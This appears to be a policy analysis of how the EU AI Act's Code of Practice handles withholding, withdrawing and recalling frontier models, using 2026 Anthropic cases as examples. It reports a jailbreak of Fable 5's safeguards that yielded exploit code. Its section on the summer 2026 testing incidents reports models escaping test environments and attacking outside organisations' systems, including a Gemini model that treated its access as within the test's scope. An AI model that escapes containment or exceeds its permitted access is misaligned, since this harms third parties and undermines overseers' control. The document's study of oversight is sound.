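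Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented limited release since the Act's duties began. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, attributes the decision against general release largely to the model's cybersecurity skills. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic thought these skills would help defenders but could also speed up attacks if they were broadly available. It therefore offered the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity work.

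Anthropic's web page for its partner programme, *Project Glasswing*, names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations. Anthropic charged for the model but committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Roughly 200 organisations had access by June, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

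Anthropic did not give the Code as a reason for its release decision. It said in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic had concluded under that policy that catastrophic risks remained low, but the threats it listed there were chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, not cyberattacks. Cyber offence is one of the Code's four specified risks, so a signatory that wanted to place a similar model on the EU market would have to determine whether the risk that led Anthropic to limit this release was acceptable.

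Vetted access disadvantages everyone the company does not choose. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* quotes a warning that selective distribution creates "a bottleneck for access to this power" and could affect Europe's technological sovereignty. By then, the Commission had spent weeks trying to get access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to the successor model, Mythos 5, three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Vetting does not have to delay access for public authorities. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its cyber model, which it had also released to only a limited number of organisations.

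### Stopping supply and taking a model back

Withdrawing and recalling a model are nearly the same when it runs on the company's servers, because users never hold a copy and the company can do both by switching off the servers.

A company could refuse new customers while continuing to serve existing ones. This would suit a risk that grows with the number of users, but not a newly discovered danger that any existing customer could cause. The company would also have to determine that the remaining risk was acceptable.

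In June 2026, Anthropic pulled two frontier models from the market on the orders of the US government. It had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners on 9 June. The two are configurations of the same model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that an export control directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, barring foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) had reported the shutdown by 12:25 am, so a company can switch off a hosted model within about seven hours.

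The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify a number of software flaws. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak. Neither of its two statements on the shutdown mentions the Code.

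If Anthropic's account is right, Measure 4.2 would probably not have required a recall. The company launched Fable 5 expecting people to find narrow jailbreaks, and an acceptance determination that already allows for them still holds when someone finds one. A universal jailbreak would remove the basis for that determination. Outsiders cannot fully check Anthropic's account because the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

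The shutdown hurt customers, but they could switch to Anthropic's other models, which stayed online. A signatory that keeps an older, already accepted model available will find it easier to withdraw a newer one. The shutdown was also incomplete. Constantin, citing Bloomberg, says some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept access to Mythos Preview. And if other models could do the same things, withdrawing these two did little to keep the reported technique from attackers.

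OpenAI faced a milder demand around the same time. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company was asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### Published weights

A company that publishes a model's weights gives every downloader a complete working copy. It can take down its own download page, but it cannot stop people from sharing the copies they already have. It cannot switch those copies off either, because they run on other people's computers.

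| Response | Model on the signatory's servers | Model with published weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence or usage limits | The signatory can monitor use and close accounts | The signatory can sue, if it learns of a breach and can find the user |
| Vetted access | Works as long as the vetting does | Impossible once anyone can download the weights |
| Withdrawal | Stops supply | Removes the official download, while copies keep circulating |
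| Recall | Disables the model for everyone | Depends on every user agreeing to delete their copy |

The EU AI Act defines a recall as any measure "aiming to" get a system back or disable its use, so a public request to delete a model's weights might technically qualify. The request would not satisfy Measure 4.2, which requires the signatory to ensure that the risks are acceptable, because people who want to misuse the model are unlikely to delete it.

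Before an open release, a signatory therefore has to find the risks acceptable without relying on being able to correct mistakes later. With a hosted model, it can partly rely on such corrections, for example by adding a filter when monitoring reveals a new form of misuse.

Measure 5.1 requires mitigations to be robust against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the signatory will distribute the model. Anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests and can run it without the filters the signatory uses on its own servers. Unless the signatory has good evidence that a safeguard survives such attacks, it should judge the model as if the safeguard were not there.

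The safety margin also has to cover a longer period. In the earlier invented example, the company added five percentage points to its model's cyber score to allow for six months of better tools. If it planned to publish the weights, six months would be too short, because people could keep improving the model for years and the company could not take the weights back.

A signatory can address some of this by releasing the model in stages. It can first offer the model through its own servers, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later if it sees nothing alarming. The delay is a real disadvantage for researchers and small companies that need to run or modify the model themselves. The signatory also learns little from hosted use about what people will do after removing the safeguards, so it still needs to run its own fine-tuning tests before publishing the weights.

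None of this bans open release. An openly released model cannot be recalled, but that matters much less if the model is far below any dangerous tier.

### Bringing a model back

After adding mitigations, a signatory can release or restore a model if a new assessment determines that its systemic risks are acceptable. That assessment starts with risk identification, because the problem may have revealed a scenario the signatory had missed.

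Fable 5 returned through a similar sequence, although under a US order. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. However, the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

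Under Measure 4.2, a signatory would have to block the reported technique, check whether variations on it still succeeded, and consider whether its original testers had not tested the model hard enough. If they had not, it should widen its safety margin. It would then have to make the acceptance determination itself, since a government's approval does not replace one. This could take longer than 19 days, because the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. However, the signatory could reuse earlier results for risks that the jailbreak did not affect.

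A company can also keep withholding a model and release a better protected successor. In its announcement of Mythos Preview, which the blogger Willison quotes, Anthropic ruled out general release of that model but said it aimed to release others in its class. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet built strong enough safeguards and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. Anthropic released Fable 5 less than three months after the limited release of Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

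Anthropic has kept the less protected version of its model restricted. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for vetted security teams and life scientists, while the public gets Fable 5.2, the same model with more safeguards. Under the Code, a signatory with two such versions could not rely on its finding about the more protected version to justify releasing the other. It would have to show that vetting makes up for the missing safeguards. It would also need a new determination before opening the restricted version to the public, because the old one would have been based on access by a small group of trusted users.

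### Withholding a model only in the EU

The Act's market terms cover only the EU. On a narrow reading of the first step in Measure 4.2, a signatory with an unfavourable finding could therefore keep its model out of the EU, sell it in the United States, and correctly say that it had not made the model available on the market.

Withholding a model only in the EU would do little to protect Europeans from cyber offence, biological weapons or loss of control. Someone in Ohio with access to the model could attack a hospital in France, and a pathogen made in Ohio could reach France too. Europeans would still be exposed to most of the danger, and their defenders would not have the model. Withholding a model only in the EU makes more sense for risks that arise from use there, such as harm to European users' mental health. Even then, the signatory would have to check where its users are, and people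 can disguise their location.

The clause's wording also counts against the narrow reading. Its opening sentence covers use as well as market supply, including use by "other actors", with no limit on where they are, so an American customer is included. The purposive approach in Recital (i) supports the same conclusion.

The signatory could make a serious argument in response that the Code does not apply where the Act does not, since the Code is a way of demonstrating compliance with the Act. Article 2 of the Act, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the market in the Union, and Article 3 defines a provider in similar terms. A company that never offers a particular model in the EU may therefore not legally be that model's provider.

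The Commission has taken a broader view at least once. In April 2026, when Anthropic's cyber models were not yet available in the EU, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Code involves an obligation to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. A remark to reporters does not settle the law, and Regnier did not say that signatories must withhold such a model worldwide.

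A signatory that withheld a dangerous model only from the EU would probably breach the commitment it had signed, at least for risks that cross borders. The AI Office might still struggle to enforce that commitment, because the statutory duty behind it may not apply to a model that nobody sells in the EU.

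## Justifying the decision to the AI Office

A signatory decides for itself whether its model's risks are acceptable, but it has to explain the decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. Commitment 7 requires the signatory to write the report before placing the model on the market and to keep it up to date.

### What the signatory has to explain

Measure 7.2, "Reasons for proceeding", sets out the core of the Model Report. The European Commission's text requires the signatory to justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used. The signatory must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether anyone outside the company, such as governments or evaluators, informed the decision. Finally, it must state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

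Those conditions are valuable because the company writes them before it knows what will go wrong. In the earlier invented example, the company set a limit in its Framework of successful attacks in 5% of attempts, so it should state in its Model Report that the justification fails above that rate. If outsiders succeed in 6% of attempts three months after launch, the company can hardly claim that its original finding still holds. However, Measure 7.2 does not require the conditions to be measurable. A company could instead write "a significant weakening of the safeguards", which would make it much easier to argue that the justification still holds.

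Most of the rest of the Model Report is evidence. Measure 7.3 requires all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and an explanation of how the testers ran and scored each test. The signatory must add at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. The samples help the Office tell why a model scored low on, for example, a hacking test. A low score is reassuring if the model tried and failed, but not if it refused the task or its tools crashed.

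The signatory must also compare how risky the model is with its safeguards in place to how risky it is when testers have drawn out its full ability. A large gap means that the decision to release the model depends heavily on the safeguards. The signatory must describe the limitations of those safeguards. It must also attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. If it used no outside evaluators, it must show that it qualified for an exception.

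The signatory must also describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. It must report anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape, such as a new design that makes powerful models much cheaper to train, or a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering) that people find harder to read than before.

The AI Office gets all this without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Small and medium-sized companies may go into less detail.

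### The timetable

Suppose a new signatory plans to launch its first model with systemic risk on Monday 1 March 2027. The latest dates the chapter allows are as follows.

| Latest date | What has to happen |
| --- | --- |
| 15 February | The company confirms its Framework |
| 22 February | The AI Office gets the Framework |
| 1 March | The AI Office gets the Model Report, or an interim version |
| 22 March | The AI Office gets the full Model Report, if the company sent an interim version |
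| September | The AI Office gets an updated Model Report, if the model is still among the company's most capable on the market and no exception applies |

The AI Office should know about the model before any of these dates, because a provider must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing a systemic-risk model.

The interim Model Report covers only the reasons for proceeding and the changes to the risk landscape, so on launch day the Office may have the company's argument that the model is safe enough but not the test results that support it. The company can send the results up to 15 business days later, but only if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. This gives the Office a little influence before a launch, since a company it distrusts has to deliver the full report on time.

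Similarly, if a deliberate change to a released model undermines the earlier justification, the signatory must finish the new assessment and the updated Model Report before releasing the change. But it has five business days after confirming the update to send the report to the Office, and can ask for the same 15-day extension. It could therefore release the new version a week before the Office sees the reasons.

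### No approval, and sometimes no Model Report

The AI Office does not approve Model Reports, and no measure in the chapter requires a signatory to wait for a reply. A company can launch its model immediately after sending the report.

A company that never releases a model may not have to write a Model Report for it, because Commitment 7 ties the report to placing a model on the market. The Office is therefore told why companies release models, but not necessarily why they withhold them, which makes it hard to know how well the withholding clause works. If a company reports ten launches and no withheld models, it may be good at building safe models or it may have lenient criteria, and a record of any models it withheld would help the Office decide which.

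Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessment and to give it to the AI Office on request. But the Office first has to suspect that there is a decision worth asking about, and a company has little reason to volunteer that it nearly released a dangerous model.

The chapter is also unclear about models that a signatory has withdrawn. If new evidence undermines the justification for accepting a model's risks, the signatory has to update the Model Report, and the update must again justify why the risks are acceptable. A signatory that has withdrawn the model because its risks are unacceptable cannot honestly write that. The sensible solution is to report the withdrawal and its reasons in the changelog that every update needs.

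### What reopens the decision after release

Under Measure 3.5, signatories must monitor their models for as long as they make them available, partly to find out whether a risk is no longer acceptable. They can do this by collecting user feedback, paying people who report flaws, or searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. If a signatory builds its model into its own products, it must monitor the model there too. The monitoring period ends when the signatory stops making the model available, even though copies of published weights may still be circulating.

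Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its chains of thought, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory chooses these evaluators using criteria it has published. It may not retaliate against them for their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. This access is probably the most useful part of the monitoring, because the evaluators lose nothing if the model comes off the market. Models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are exempt.

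Measure 7.6 lists events that can require a signatory to reconsider its decision. One of the conditions in the Model Report may have come true, or the model's capabilities or uses may have changed. An accident or near miss also counts, even if it involved a competitor's similar model. So does a materially better way of testing models, since old results may no longer be good evidence of what the model can do. The signatory must repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that one of these events has materially undermined its justification.

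If the model has contributed to a serious incident, Commitment 9 sets separate deadlines for an initial report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
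| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline for the initial report runs from when the signatory becomes aware of the model's involvement, which may be long after the event. A suspicion that the model was involved is enough if it is reasonably likely to be true. The initial report describes the harm, the chain of events as far as the signatory knows it, and what the signatory has done or intends to do in response. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of the resolution.

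A signatory does not automatically have to withdraw its model after an incident. But under the chapter's glossary, an incident counts as resolved only once the signatory has taken measures to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Until then, the signatory has to keep sending updates, even if it has compensated the victims.

### What the Commission can do

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks. A European Commission FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls technical compliance dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice". The Office has held these dialogues since the duties took effect in August 2025, and may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

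An investigation can start with a warning from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give the relevant facts and its reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, after informing the AI Board. It can also act without an alert, and can learn of problems from whistleblowers or companies that build products on the model.

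The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission has to explain the purpose of the request and set a deadline. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because without reliable information the Office cannot tell whether a provider is meeting its obligations. The power also closes some gaps in the Code. For example, the Commission could demand the test results behind an interim Model Report before the 15 business days are up.

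If the information is insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself after consulting the Board. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows it to appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which lays down the procedure, allows the Commission to ask for the model's weights and for the same access as the provider's own employees. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are testing.

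Article 93 then lets the Commission ask the provider to take mitigation measures, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In a structured dialogue beforehand, the provider can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

The European Commission's text of Article 93 allows the Commission to request mitigation measures only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Oddly, it sets no such condition for requesting that a model be withdrawn from the market, which is a more drastic measure. In practice, every request has to be "necessary and appropriate", which should rule out withdrawal where a mitigation such as a better filter would be enough.

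Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a provider can be fined solely for intentionally or negligently failing to comply with a measure requested under it. The same applies to refusing access for an evaluation, ignoring a request for information, or answering one misleadingly.

### How large a fine can be

Article 101 of the AI Act caps the fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million.

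| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The smaller company therefore faces a higher maximum fine relative to its size. For a company growing very fast, the maximum can be well under 3% of its current revenue, because the calculation uses the previous year's figure.

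These are maximum fines. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, though steps in its investigation restart that period. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

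A company expecting to earn billions from a model might risk a €600 million fine, but it would be less willing to risk losing the EU market for that model. The power to request withdrawal therefore probably deters reckless launches more than the fine does.

### Breaching the Code and breaching the Act

Article 101 allows fines for infringing the Act, but does not mention infringing a code. Two cases show the difference.

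If a signatory tests its model properly and has adequate safeguards but sends its full Model Report a month late, it has broken Measure 7.7 of the Code. It has probably not infringed Article 55 of the Act, which sets no date for such a document, so the Commission would struggle to fine it for the delay. The Commission could impose a fine if it had formally requested the document under Article 91 and the company had failed to provide it.

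If a signatory concludes that its model poses an unacceptable biological risk and launches it anyway, it breaks Measure 4.2. The Commission would also have a strong case that the company infringed its duty under Article 55 to mitigate the risk. The main evidence would be the company's own assessment, which would also make it hard to deny that the company acted intentionally or at least negligently, as Article 101 requires for a fine.

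Signing the Code can reduce a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account. In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) says it may treat commitments "implemented in line with" an adequate code as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. A company that signs and then ignores the relevant measure should therefore expect little benefit. The Commission could perhaps treat a broken commitment as a reason to raise the fine, since Article 101 does not say that commitments can only lower it, but the guidelines do not mention that possibility.

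The European Commission's *General FAQ* also states that the Commission will not necessarily treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they do not fully implement them immediately after signing. That leniency was meant for measures that take time to set up, such as new cybersecurity, and would be a poor excuse for launching a model despite an unfavourable finding.

A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time, so a company that dislikes the result of its assessment could leave before the launch. It would gain little, since Article 55 would still apply. The Commission suggests that companies outside the Code compare their measures with the Code's one by one, so the company would probably have to explain why it has no equivalent of Measure 4.2. It might also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

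### Whether the AI Office hears too late

One criticism of this arrangement is that the AI Office learns the reasons for a release too late to prevent it. The signatory can send its justification on launch day and its test results three weeks later. If the Office then finds that the testers missed something important, millions of people may already be using the model, and the signatory cannot take back any weights it has published.

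The Commission's guidelines encourage informal cooperation during training, especially for models with systemic risk, so the AI Office may know a good deal about a model before the company submits its paperwork. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Office can also evaluate models before release. Article 92 supports this, because it does not require a model to be on the market already. If a model runs on the company's own servers, a withdrawal can take effect within hours.

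A signatory needs no permission to launch a model, but since August 2026 the Commission has in principle been able to stop it. Article 5 of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also have found an infringement at first sight, which is a lower standard than proving one.

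A company might challenge such an order in court. The regulation rests on two provisions of the Act that call for detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and neither mentions interim measures. Article 93 does not mention preventing a model from reaching the market. Article 101 does not list defying an interim order as a ground for a fine, so the Commission might have to rely on the underlying infringement to impose one. The company could also argue that it cannot have infringed the Act with a model it has not yet released.

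Even if the power survives a challenge, the Office can use it only if it learns of the danger in time. It will probably have enough information if the company cooperated during training, but not if the company said little and sent an interim Model Report on launch day, unless a whistleblower comes forward. The criticism is therefore weak for hosted models from cooperative companies, but strong for published weights and irreversible harms. Requiring the Measure 7.2 justification two weeks before launch, at least where the criticism is strong, would give the Office time to object without making it a licensing authority. The Code already sets that deadline for confirming the Framework.

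The Office would also need staff to read the justification. When the Code came out, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter called for 100 staff in the Office's AI Safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act. They warned that its staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. In 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds.

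The AI Office is adding staff, though reports differ on when. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported at the end of July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the combined staff of the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit at 71, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. The 38 and the 40 may be largely the same posts.

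The Office has been slow to fill senior roles. Applications to become its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty when Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* appeared in 2025. The Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, only as enforcement began, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The scientific panel had held its first meeting shortly before.

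Once the Office decides to investigate a model, it can hire outside experts for evaluations, so it can do more than its own staff could alone. Deciding which models to investigate is harder to outsource. For each new model, the Office's staff have to read the company's argument and test results closely enough to notice a weak safety margin or a missing scenario. The safety unit is less than half the size the chairs recommended, so staff will probably examine some Model Reports much more closely than others.

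## Models still in development or used only inside the company

The public often cannot yet use a company's most capable model. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and Anthropic's staff made substantial use of Claude Opus 4.7 before its launch. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a chapter of a legal commentary, cites both examples, along with METR's estimate that in early 2026 companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

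An unreleased model can still do harm if someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or it escapes a test environment. Companies also use their models to help build the next ones, so a fault in one could carry over into its successor. It therefore matters whether Measure 4.2 can require a signatory to stop training a model or to stop its own staff from using it.

### What the Code asks for before release

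Measure 4.2 covers a model's "development" and "use" as well as its supply, and much of the rest of the chapter also applies before launch. Recital (a) calls for appropriate measures throughout a model's life cycle, including development before release. Measure 1.2 requires lighter evaluations at chosen trigger points, such as when training compute reaches a certain amount or when more people get access. The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

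Suppose a company is halfway through training a model when a planned automated test suggests that the model can carry out most steps of a cyberattack. Under Measure 1.2, the company must investigate further, possibly with a full assessment. If it cannot then determine that the risks are acceptable, it must take appropriate measures before proceeding.

Keeping an unreleased model off the market changes nothing, so the company has to rely on the other two steps in Measure 4.2, which are mitigating the risks and assessing them again. It could tighten its security against theft, cut the test environment off from the internet, or give fewer employees access. It would have to stop training only if no such measure made the risks acceptable. So even on a broad reading, the clause does not ban companies from training dangerous models. The company would more often have to stop staff from using a model,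 since it can do that without abandoning the training run.

### What the Act leaves out

The main objection comes from Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Recital 97 similarly states that providers' obligations should apply "once" their models are on the market.

The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could therefore argue that the model it is training is not yet legally a general-purpose AI model, and so cannot be one with systemic risk.

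The Code cannot fill this gap by itself, because it only helps a signatory demonstrate compliance with Article 55. If Article 55 does not apply to a model in training, a signatory that ignores Measure 4.2 may have broken its commitment under the Code, but the Commission cannot fine it for doing so.

The AI evaluation group Apollo Research reads the exclusion in Article 2(8) as covering early experiments, pre-training (the long first phase that produces a base model) and the further training that improves the model, as long as they come before any deployment. Pistillo thinks the exclusion could cover all of these activities or only some.

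### The Commission's view of the life cycle

The Commission, however, considers a model's life cycle to "begin at the start of the large pre-training run", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site that quotes the July 2025 guidelines. Any later development by the provider is part of the same life cycle. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) concludes that the obligations apply from the start of the pre-training run.

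The Commission repeated this position after the testing incidents of summer 2026. In comments quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), it said that providers must assess and mitigate a model's systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

The Act offers some support for the broader reading. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of being able to foresee that a model will pass the compute threshold, which will often be before release. LexisNexis contrasts the research exclusion with the Commission's acknowledgement that certain duties relate to the development stage, and gives notification as an example. Article 55 also lists development among the sources of systemic risk that providers must address. A company could reply that "development" has a meaning even on the narrow reading, because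 companies keep developing their models after release.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A signatory would also find it harder than other companies to argue that "development" in Measure 4.2 means only development after release, because Recital (i) of the chapter ties the chapter's interpretation to AI Office guidance.

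One way to reconcile the guidelines with Article 2(8) is to read the duty as one the Commission can enforce only once the company places the model on the market. The company would then have to be able to show that it had managed the risks from the start of pre-training. The end of Recital 97 fits this reading, since the carve-out for research does not affect the obligation to comply when a model later reaches the market. On this reading, a company that ignored an alarming test result during training could be in breach only if it later released the model.

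A weakness of this compromise is that Article 2(8) excludes the activity itself, and a later launch does not obviously bring an earlier activity back within the Act. By launch day, a company can still document its past training but can no longer pause it.

### Models that only staff use

The case for applying the Act is stronger once employees start using a model for their work. The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when a company puts a system into service, which the Act defines to include supplying one for the company's "own use in the Union".

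Staff usually use a model through a system, such as a coding agent with access to the company's files. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its model into its own system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market. Pistillo finds this the more persuasive of two arguments for covering internal use. The other is that "placing on the market" includes use in the provider's own business. Pistillo doubts that the phrase naturally means this, and points out that this reading would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

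Recital 97 contains an exception for models that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect anyone's rights, but the next sentence says that models with systemic risk should "always be subject" to the relevant obligations. In its questions and answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission reads the two sentences together and does not allow the exception for models with systemic risk.

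Pistillo also argues that leaving these models out would be odd, because the Act would then cover a company's internal systems if they ran on narrow, less capable models, but not if they ran on the general-purpose models that could do the most damage.

#### The exemption for scientific research

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts models built and deployed for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A company might claim this exemption for its internal models by arguing that they are used for research. The Act does not define scientific research, but Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately, and the Act applies to a system that results from such research once the company puts it into service.

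To find the boundary, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which also distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour, but not a model that a company uses to make its next commercial model more capable.

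The analogy has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. Scale is a poor guide to whether a project is scientific, because the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly qualifies. Purpose is not much clearer, since a company may build its next product on what began as basic research. But the word "sole" resolves many of the cases that matter here, because a model that staff also use to write code for the company's products does not have science as its only purpose.

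#### Use outside the EU

The Act's territorial scope is a bigger obstacle. An internal coding agent that only employees in San Francisco use is not obviously in use "in the Union". Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply if the company sends the system's output, such as research results, to staff in the EU to work with. It is unclear how far this goes, and a company could try to avoid the question by not giving its EU staff access to the model or its output.

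### Which reading is stronger

The broad reading of the Code is clearly stronger, because the narrow reading requires ignoring much of the chapter. Whether the Commission can enforce the broad reading depends mainly on what the company has already done with the model.

| Model | Does the Act apply? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model that the company is only training and testing | Probably not before release | Article 2(8) excludes these activities |
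| New model that staff in the EU use for ordinary work | Probably | The company has put a system containing the model into service |
| New model that only staff outside the EU use | Doubtful | The use may not be "in the Union" |
| Model built and used only for scientific research | No | Article 2(6) exempts it |
| New version of a model already on the EU market | Yes, on the Commission's view of the life cycle | The new version counts as the same model |

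The last row limits the exclusion considerably. Once a company has released one version of a model, any further training of that model comes after it was placed on the market. The exclusion therefore matters most for a model from a new pre-training run, which may be the model whose abilities the company understands least.

If a signatory finds an unacceptable risk in a model that its EU staff already use, it should restrict that use, and the Commission would have a reasonable case against it if it did not. If the signatory finds the same risk in a new model it is still training, it has promised to act, but the Commission would struggle to enforce that promise before release. The Court of Justice could change this by adopting the Commission's view that the duties begin with pre-training.

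### The testing incidents of summer 2026

Several companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had reached other organisations' systems during tests. In July, OpenAI reported that its models had breached the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Google said the model had treated its means of access as within the scope of the test.

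The incidents show why it matters whether the withholding clause covers development. Keeping a model off the market does not prevent accidents in the company's own tests. A duty to take appropriate measures before continuing could help, for example by requiring the company to fix the test environment first.

#### The Commission's inquiries

By late September, the Commission had sent AI providers its first formal requests for information, on security, external testing and monitoring after release. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that the AI Office's requests also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’*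 (2026), which relays the Euronews report, both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings.

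#### Whether the Act covers the incidents

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption for research. This theory follows the Commission's view of the life cycle, but Article 2(8) is a direct objection to it because testing is one of the activities the article excludes.

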